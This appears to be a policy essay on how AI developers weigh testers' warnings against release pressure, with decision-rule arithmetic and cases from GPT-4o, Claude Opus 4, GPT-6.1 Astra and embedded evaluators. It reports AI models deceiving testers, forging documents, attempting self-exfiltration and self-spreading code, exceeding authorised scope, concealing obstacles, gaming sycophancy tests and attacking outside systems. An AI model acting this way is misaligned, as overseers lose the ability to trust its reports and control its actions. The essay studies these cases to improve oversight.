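Targets can influence a release decision even if nobody orders staff to ignore a risk. At BP, senior managers' performance agreements emphasised the finances of their business units. The agreements also covered safety, but measured it by injuries to workers, which mostly come from slips and falls. The Texas City refinery had a low injury rate but hundreds of unplanned gas releases and fires a year, so a manager could meet every target while an explosion became more likely. Six years before the Texas City explosion, BP had ordered a 25% cut in operating costs, so a manager who took the vapour clouds seriously would have had little money for repairs.

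In early 2023, OpenAI started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, with help from an audience measurement company it later bought. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, OpenAI was counting the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT as a point in favour of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

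That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The message suggests that the same pressure continued after the embarrassing rollback and that managers now saw a safer model's manner as a commercial problem, though it came too late to explain the decision made in April.

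OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a reported fault may itself bring people back, as flattery can. In that case, managers should set the growth figure aside and consider what other evidence they have about each version.

Competition also reduces the time available for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new OpenAI models, compared with months in earlier years. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can run a fixed set of questions in a day instead of weeks, but it saves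 much less time in finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. METR, a non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, wrote that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time.

In 2026, when two employees questioned how model tests were monitored, OpenAI's executives answered that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. But that September, the company cancelled a planned model because of its own researchers' findings. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing how many days testers had with the final version of each model. Until then, an employee can check whether the launch date was set before the testing plan, and whether anyone would postpone it if testers found a problem on the last day.

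### The case for releasing anyway

Developers who release a product despite a tester's doubts can make a serious argument from the limits of testing. In a Risk&Regulation article, John Downer describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some accidents come from trivial events that combine in ways no engineer could have predicted. Perrow's example was the near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. By his account, it began when moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves in the cooling system while the backup valves happened to be closed. A chatbot used by millions of people allows many more such combinations than a power station does.

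A limited release can reveal rare faults that a small group of testers would probably miss, which supports the developers' argument. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, fifty testers holding twenty conversations each would have, as a group, less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A limited release with 100,000 conversations would produce about ten cases. Another month with the same fifty testers would add little by comparison. Microsoft's executives were right that they could not have learned everything Bing's users would try in a laboratory.

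Delaying a release can also harm users, sometimes by leaving them with a less safe model. If testers had found GPT-5 cold, as some users later did, and OpenAI had held it back for two months in response, hundreds of millions of people would have spent those months using a model that handled delusional thinking worse.

Managers also discount warnings because they hear so many vague worries. Suppose thirty people try a good update, and each has a 5% chance of feeling that something is wrong. The chance that at least one of them objects is 79%. A manager who has approved twenty such updates has heard about fifteen sets of objections that came to nothing, so the belief that a tester's unease usually means very little comes from experience rather than arrogance. In an editorial in the same issue of Risk&Regulation, Michael Power asks about the dangers of reacting to "every 'weak signal' and every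 whistleblower". He notes that where people fear blame, they respond to incidents often but less meaningfully. A company that stopped for each objection might train its staff to object routinely to protect themselves.

Managers may have less reason than they think to fear that acting on warnings that prove false will make people ignore later ones. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina instead. Fran approached later that year, and the researchers found no sign that the earlier false alarm had discouraged people from evacuating. The result may not apply as well to product teams, because residents facing a hurricane have more at stake than a team facing a delay.

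### Which faults a company can reverse

The argument for learning through release depends on being able to undo what goes wrong. When companies call a release reversible, they tend to mean only that they can withdraw the product, which does not necessarily undo its effects.

| Fault | How the company could stop it | What stopping it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies from Bing's chatbot | Microsoft limited the length of chats within days | Distress to people who had already read them |
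| Flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o | OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day | A user's decision to stop taking medication |
| A Cruise car moving off after a collision | Nobody could step in before it moved | The pedestrian's injuries |
| Dangerous abilities in a model that anyone can download | The developer can delete its own copy | Copies on other people's computers |

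The developers' case is fairly strong for the Bing chatbot, because the fault was obvious and quickly fixed, and most people who encountered it were more startled than hurt. The case fails completely for the Cruise car, because being ready to recall the fleet could not have helped the woman under the car.

The flattering model falls between the two, and there the size of the release matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million would do something irreversible because of the model's advice. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, that is 500 people. A trial with 1% of users would have reduced the number to five, and OpenAI could still have learned from five million people. The benefits of real-world testing therefore justify a small release much better than the full one OpenAI completed in two days.

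A company also has to notice a fault before it can reverse a release. Users complained about the April update's flattery at once because it was absurd. But someone whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging has no complaint to make, and in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could learn very little from users who were in danger. Before accepting that a release is reversible, a manager should ask which staff would notice this particular fault, how long that would take, and what would happen to users in the meantime.

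Reversing a release can become harder the longer people use the product. OpenAI could withdraw the April update within days, but by August some users were so attached to GPT-4o that their protests led the company to bring it back.

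## Deciding whether a warning should delay a release

Once a manager has heard a warning and understood it, the manager still has to decide whether it justifies a delay. The company should wait if the probability of a serious fault, multiplied by the cost of the harm, is greater than the cost of waiting. With p for the probability, H for the cost of the harm and D for the cost of the delay, the rule is to wait when

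p × H > D

or, equivalently, when p is greater than D/H. If the harm would cost ten times as much as the delay, the company should wait whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. For now, this assumes that the delay would reveal the fault and give staff time to repair it.

H should include harm to users, and D should include whatever users lose by waiting. A company that counts only its own lost sales and legal bills will set H too low, because many people harmed by a product never sue.

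### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of a company's releases have a serious fault, and that the harm from releasing one is ten times as bad as a delay. Testers say a version feels "off" before 60% of faulty releases, but also before 15% of sound ones. A/B tests go well for 70% of faulty releases and 80% of sound ones. The table follows 10,000 releases through these steps, and its last row replaces the A/B test with one that faulty releases rarely pass.

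| Releases that remain | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Testers said "off" | 300 | 1,425 | 17% |
| Testers said "off", A/B result good (70% of faulty, 80% of sound) | 210 | 1,140 | 16% |
| Testers said "off", sharper test good (16% of faulty, 80% of sound) | 48 | 1,140 | 4% |

The testers' complaint raises the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 17%. The good A/B result lowers it only to about 16%, still above the 10% threshold, so the company should wait. If good results were five times as likely for sound releases as for faulty ones, as in the last row, the probability would fall to about 4% despite the same complaint, and the company should go ahead.

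A good A/B result is weak evidence that a release is sound, because faulty releases get good results nearly as often as sound ones. A manager can check for this by asking whether the same result would be about as likely with the fault the testers suspect as without it. If so, the result should hardly affect the decision, however many users took part.

The calculation also assumes that the fault does not improve the A/B result, but flattery can, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. If 90% of faulty versions did well in the test, compared with 80% of sound ones, a good result would raise the probability of a fault from 17% to 19%.

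A company will rarely know these percentages well. At OpenAI's pace of five major GPT-4o updates a year, a 5% fault rate would mean one serious failure every four years, which is too few to learn from. Quite small changes in the inputs can also change the decision. If testers said "off" before 30% of sound releases instead of 15%, the probability after the good A/B result would be about 8%, and the company should release. Repeating the calculation with a low and a high guess for each figure is sensible because it shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision and, if so, which figure the manager should debate.

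The ratio of harm to delay often matters more than the warning. If the harm would be fifty times as bad as the delay, the fault probability that justifies a delay falls to 2%. The company's ordinary fault rate of 5% exceeds that before anyone complains, and even when testers are satisfied the probability is 2.4%. At that ratio, the company should do the extra checking before every release, whatever its testers think.

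### When a delay may find nothing

Delays often find nothing, even when there is something to find. If q is the chance that a delay would reveal an existing fault, the rule becomes

p × q × H > D

In the example, with p at about 16% and harm at ten times the cost of delay, waiting is worthwhile only if q is at least 64%. Below that, the company should prefer an immediate release to a full delay, even though the risk is just as high. If a manager postpones a launch for three weeks "to be safe" without deciding what anyone will look for, q is probably low.

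A short test aimed at the testers' complaint costs less than a general delay and may be more likely to find the fault. Suppose a full delay costs $1 million and a serious fault does $10 million of harm. Suppose also that a two-day test costs $100,000 and finds 80% of faults of the suspected kind. If the test finds one, the company pays for a full delay to repair it.

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
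| Release now | $1.56 million |
| Full delay, certain to find a fault | $1 million |
| Full delay, 50% chance of finding a fault | $1.78 million |
| Two-day targeted test, 80% chance of finding a fault | $0.54 million |

The figure for the targeted test is the sum of $100,000 for the test itself, about $124,000 on average for repairs, and about $311,000 for harm from faults the test misses. It leaves out the cost of false positives, which would add a little.

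The company can also use the test to decide when to stop looking. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from about 16% to 3.6%, well below the threshold, and the company can reasonably release the product. Without a figure like this, a cautious manager could ask for another week after every clean result.

### Options between release and refusal

If a tester warns that a chatbot "feels off", staff could design the two-day test in about an hour. They would ask the tester for the conversations that caused concern, write fifty similar prompts, run them on the old and new versions, and have people compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. This works when the tester can point to examples and the fault appears quickly.

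Releasing a model to a smaller audience, as in the 1% trial suggested earlier for GPT-4o, limits the harm while the company learns. Whom to include depends on the fault. A company needs a random sample of ordinary users to find out whether a chatbot flatters people. If the danger is deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to choose customers the company trusts, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that security concerns led the Trump administration to ask OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer.

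If the danger lies in one feature, the company can release the rest of the product. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved. In early August 2026, the company said it would slow Astra's development and do more testing and security work before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety framework.

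The evidence proved correct, but OpenAI released the model on 3 September after strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, and that OpenAI at first let only a group of testers use Astra for such work.

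That delay of about four weeks did not remove the dangerous ability, but it gave OpenAI time to restrict it. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Some of the people waiting were presumably defenders who wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Such restrictions also depend on the model continuing to refuse when people try to trick it, and they would not help against a fault like flattery, which can appear in any answer.

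Lastly, a company can release the product with a withdrawal rule set in advance. Suppose a chatbot normally draws two serious complaints a day per 100,000 users. The company gives a new version to 100,000 people and promises to withdraw it if seven or more such complaints arrive in one day. If the complaint rate is unchanged, random variation has only about a 6% chance of triggering a withdrawal within two weeks. If the new version has quadrupled the rate to eight a day, the chance of a withdrawal is 69% on the first day and 90% by the end of the second.

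Staff should decide before the launch how many complaints would make them withdraw the product, because a team that has just spent months on it may dismiss seven or even nine as bad luck. The trigger must also count something that the suspected fault would produce. Complaints would have been a good measure of Bing's hostility, but they are a poor one for a chatbot that encourages delusions. A trigger is useless if the company cannot withdraw the product. Analytics Insight quotes Altman on OpenAI's decision to delay a model that people could download and run themselves: "once weights are released, they can't be recalled."

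### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early version of the model. According to its summary, which Anthropic included in the safety report published with the model (the system card), this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept it up when testers asked follow-up questions. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading programs.

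Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed the results largely, though not entirely, to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, a problem staff had not yet corrected. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, never used an ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest, and gave some tests obviously artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co." These are good reasons to doubt that the snapshot would have deceived people often in normal use. But they do not explain why it behaved so much worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, a difference Anthropic called "highly concerning".

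Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version on 22 May. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice that week, which was public only because Anthropic had published it. The company did not release the snapshot that Apollo had warned about, so in that sense it followed the advice. But it already knew about the problem and may never have meant to release such an early version. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or thorough, or it may have changed very little.

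It is also uncertain how well the repair worked, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It judged from similar scenarios, many of them in an automated audit, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, called it "a strange choice" to pay for Apollo's evaluation, receive that advice and not bring Apollo back. The same contributor thought companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were far worse.

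*Notes on Claude 4 system card* gives a technical reason for a second outside test. A glaring fault can hide subtler ones because testers attribute every odd result to it. The snapshot's willingness to obey harmful prompts could have been hiding another cause of deception, which testers would see only after Anthropic had fixed that willingness. The essay also grants that a catastrophe was unlikely and that releasing earlier has some value because anyone can then test the model.

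Repeating Apollo's tests looks like a good example of short, targeted testing. The scenarios already existed, and Anthropic could have used them to check its specific claim that it had fixed the fault. A poor result could have justified a delay, and a good one would have been much stronger evidence of a fix than results from different tests. Anthropic may have had too little time to repeat Apollo's tests, or may have thought its own audit was enough.

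The finished model also kept some faults that Anthropic had found itself. When the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company accepted it for two separate reasons, both of which outsiders could in principle examine: the model seldom started such attempts, and the company believed its security would stop them.

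### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, it had a much more precise warning than the one about GPT-4o. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it continued tasks without asking the user for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

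The model was also better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The second improvement may have been linked to the fault, since a model that keeps going when something blocks it will complete more tasks and also break more rules. Jain described the balance as "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness", in a statement Kobie quotes. An A/B test that counted completed tasks could easily have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, for much the same reason that users' ratings favoured flattery.

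The decision rule helps explain why this case was easier than GPT-4o. The warning came with test results that managers could compare directly with the previous model's. Delay had fairly small downsides, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The harm had also become easier to imagine. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the company had just disclosed that its agents had gone onto government websites without authorisation. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

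OpenAI also had reasons to hold the model back that had little to do with the test results. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and technology companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models. A company in that position may be more willing to delay a release and may get more public credit for it. This does not make the decision wrong, but it makes it harder to predict what OpenAI would do with similar results under less pressure.

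Reports differ on how final the decision was. NPR, which carried an Associated Press story, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Gangwar thought a later launch was still possible. It is also unclear how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard, and whether OpenAI stopped the release under a fixed rule or on its managers' judgement.

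On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer Astra model. If the October launch had gone ahead, customers would have had GPT-6.1 Astra about two to seven weeks before its successor. That is a rough measure of what they lost because of the caution, although the newer model may have been better than the one they missed.

The successor's results were mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which is a form of the dishonesty about actions that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently judged the problem mild enough to release the models, and added instructions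 to its coding agent that reduced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had held back a model for safety reasons long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English, but said it would not yet publish the full version because it was concerned that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in large quantities. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, though Kobie, like many others, remembers this as a refusal to release the model.

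OpenAI released GPT-2 for download, so it could not have withdrawn the model if something went wrong. Releasing a weaker version first was a reasonable substitute for a trial with fewer users. If people had misused the small model badly, the company could have withheld the larger ones. The nine months between the first and last releases also gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and to build software to detect its output.

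In November 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", a finding consistent with both sides of the argument over its staged release. Supporters can argue that caution helped prevent misuse, or at least that it was worth checking before taking an irreversible step. Critics can argue that the danger was never as great as OpenAI suggested, and that the delay brought the company publicity while keeping other researchers from studying the full model.

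The delay also could not have protected the public for much longer. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model, about three months before OpenAI released the original. If others can soon build the same model, a delay mainly gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use it. During the GPT-2 delay, people produced detection software and some research on misuse. But later models wrote much better text, and within a few years people no longer needed to detect GPT-2's output.

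## Rules made in advance that give testers' warnings force

Weighing a possible fault against the losses from a delay means guessing several of the figures. By launch day the losses from waiting are obvious, because customers expect the product, while the harm from the fault is still only a possibility. A manager who wants to go ahead can adjust a guess slightly in favor of release without lying. A company can guard against this by deciding early, before anyone knows whose product the rule will delay, which findings will stop a release.

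### What changes when the rule comes first

A rule made in advance settles which evidence counts. Suppose a company runs five independent checks, and a version with a certain fault has a 50% chance of passing each. If the company has already named one check as decisive, the faulty version gets through half the time. If managers instead see all five results before choosing which to rely on, they will have at least one pass to cite 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). With GPT-4o, OpenAI's managers had no rule about which kind of evidence should count when the concern was the model's manner.

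With a rule in place, a tester also only has to show that the agreed condition has occurred, rather than persuade managers that the launch should wait. Persuading them would mean arguing about sales and competitors with people who know more about both. Managers benefit too, since they can point to the rule when explaining a delay to their own superiors.

Any fixed rule will sometimes delay a good product, but starting with a short, targeted test limits the delay.

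### Vague triggers, exceptions and dependent testers

A trigger can be vague even when it contains a number. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) states that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

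A good trigger specifies what happens when the measurement is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed. If the threshold is 2 and an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 10%, there is roughly a 44% chance that the true figure is above the threshold. A rule that resolved doubt in favour of the warning, by treating the threshold as crossed unless the company was 95% sure it was not, would apply to any estimate above about 1.72. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar practice, in which the company has treated models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule that out.

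Some triggers depend on things that nobody can yet measure well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and that a model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test. A company is therefore better off with a trigger that people can observe, such as two testers reporting the same fault, than with one that depends on whether a model is "aligned".

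Exceptions can undo even a precise rule. In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement, but such a rule should withstand competitive pressure. A company can also rewrite its rules. OpenAI presents material changes in its governance framework to a board committee and publishes them within 30 days, so it could relax a requirement and release a model before the public learned of the change.

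Finally, these rules work only if testers report the faults they find. A tester whose pay depends on the product's manager has a reason to overlook faults, and outside firms can have the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. For testers on staff, someone outside the product team can set their pay and review their work.

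### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised that it would explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release, and that faults such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, a tester who said a model felt off would have had a real chance of stopping its launch.

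| Promise | What OpenAI has since made public | Shown to be kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour faults can block a launch | It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 | Yes, at least once |
| Testers' impressions can block a launch despite good A/B results | How it weighed such impressions is not public | Cannot be seen from outside |
| Sycophancy tests before release | It published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Yes, for GPT-5 |
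| An opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 | No |
| An explanation of known limitations with each update | It reported two weaker results with GPT-6.2 in November 2026 | Yes, for GPT-6.2 |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the promises had an effect, because its reported faults concerned its behaviour rather than misuse by criminals. But those faults showed up in test results, so OpenAI's managers did not have to choose between a tester's unease and good test results, as they had to with GPT-4o.

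It is nearly impossible for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI would now make that harder choice differently. The public can see whether a model has been released, but not whether OpenAI held it back because testers disliked it or launched it over their objections. OpenAI could make the promise checkable by publishing, with each release, how many testers objected and what the company did about it.

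OpenAI published the sycophancy scores in GPT-5's system card, three months after the promise. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward during training, so the new model may partly have learned to score well rather than to be less sycophantic. OpenAI did not specify in the card what score would have stopped the launch, or whether every later update had to pass the test.

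The alpha phase has the weakest record. An extract from the GPT-5.5 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, which analyses such documents for regulatory risk, describes feedback from early-access partners on real uses. Volunteers from the public may be more likely than these partners to ask a chatbot about their marriage or medication. OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so releasing any one model without it would not break the promise.

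The promise to publish limitations has worked better. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI disclosed that the new models tend not to mention obstacles. Releasing a model with a known behaviour fault does not break the first promise, which was to consider blocking a launch over such faults. However, OpenAI has not said publicly how bad this fault would have had to be to block the release, so outsiders cannot judge whether it applied its rule or made an exception.

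### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they wanted this. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model shortly before release, too late to catch anything like the Hugging Face attack.

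Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

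METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

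Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under terms that looked much worse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. They based their work solely on the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access see more information that a company wants to keep secret, so their conclusions may be better founded but harder for readers to check.

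OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Their projects differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | The company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its conclusions, and how far they rest on redacted evidence | Can redact non-public information |
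| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
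| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only | Approves Transluce's staff and can redact non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons as the work goes on | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's terms for Apollo and its projects for METR and Goodfire. The possible delay in publishing findings follows principles that OpenAI released in September, which include time to fix a finding before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a fault like flattery in a product already on sale, because users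 could protect themselves better if they knew about it.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

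The missing Slack access matters because OpenAI's testers discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy there, according to three employees. An assessor who saw only the test scores and user ratings would have had much the same information as the managers who approved the release. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not pre-approved, so a worried tester cannot confidentially bypass a manager by going to them. Apollo can report what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

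The four groups also depend on OpenAI to different degrees. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it does little to constrain the people who decide when to release them.

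None of the published terms lets an outside assessor stop a release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the safety of the company's models "remains our responsibility". Transluce comes closest to a veto, because its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions there. In 2024 OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay releases, but the committee would still have to use it.

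Timing also limits the assessors' influence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart, and Apollo's project will last about seventeen weeks, so its final report may describe models that customers have stopped using. Some assessments are not tied to launches. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to examine whole companies at regular intervals, which suits dangers that arise during development but leaves individual releases unchecked. Assessors can still change a company's mind, and OpenAI says outside tests have informed its deployment decisions.

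### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following its voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code decides in advance how it will judge whether a severe risk is acceptable, assesses the model before releasing it in the EU, and does not go ahead if the risk is too high. It sends its findings to the EU's AI Office in a model report.

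California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the state's approval before a release.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. A tester could then compare a new finding with those conditions instead of arguing the whole case again.

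However, the framework covers only severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Its categories are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference, not flattery. It thinks monitoring after release will often deal with such manipulation better than tests beforehand. A company could follow the whole framework and still release a chatbot that praised a user for stopping medication.

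SB 53 also gives some employees a protected way to raise warnings. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the sender monthly on the investigation, and report to directors quarterly. This would have helped several of the people whose emails went unanswered, but it covers only staff who work on critical safety risks, and only their warnings about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. It would not usually cover a designer who thinks a chatbot is too agreeable.

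In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI could give its May 2025 promises much more legal weight by moving them into its framework. But the penalty also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks loosely. Promises made elsewhere may carry some legal risk too. ConductAtlas notes that the US Federal Trade Commission could examine safety claims in a system card under its powers against deceptive practices.

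UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles that Koopman helped write and the safety organisation UL first published in 2020. A manufacturer that follows it prepares a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. An independent assessor checks the argument, and the manufacturer keeps measuring whether its claims hold once the vehicles are on the road. If Cruise had claimed in a safety case that its cars stayed out of marked construction zones, every car that entered one would have been evidence against the claim, and Cruise would have had to correct the argument or the cars. The standard sets no passing score, and the assessor cannot take vehicles off the road.

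### A model release rule

For ordinary behaviour faults, then, a company mostly has to write its own rule. The main choice is how many testers must object before the rule applies. The table returns to the earlier example of thirty testers, each with a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a good version:

| Reports needed | Good versions held for a check | Chance of catching a fault that 10% of testers notice | Chance of catching a fault that 30% notice |
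|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Two | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| Three | 19% | 59% | Over 99% |

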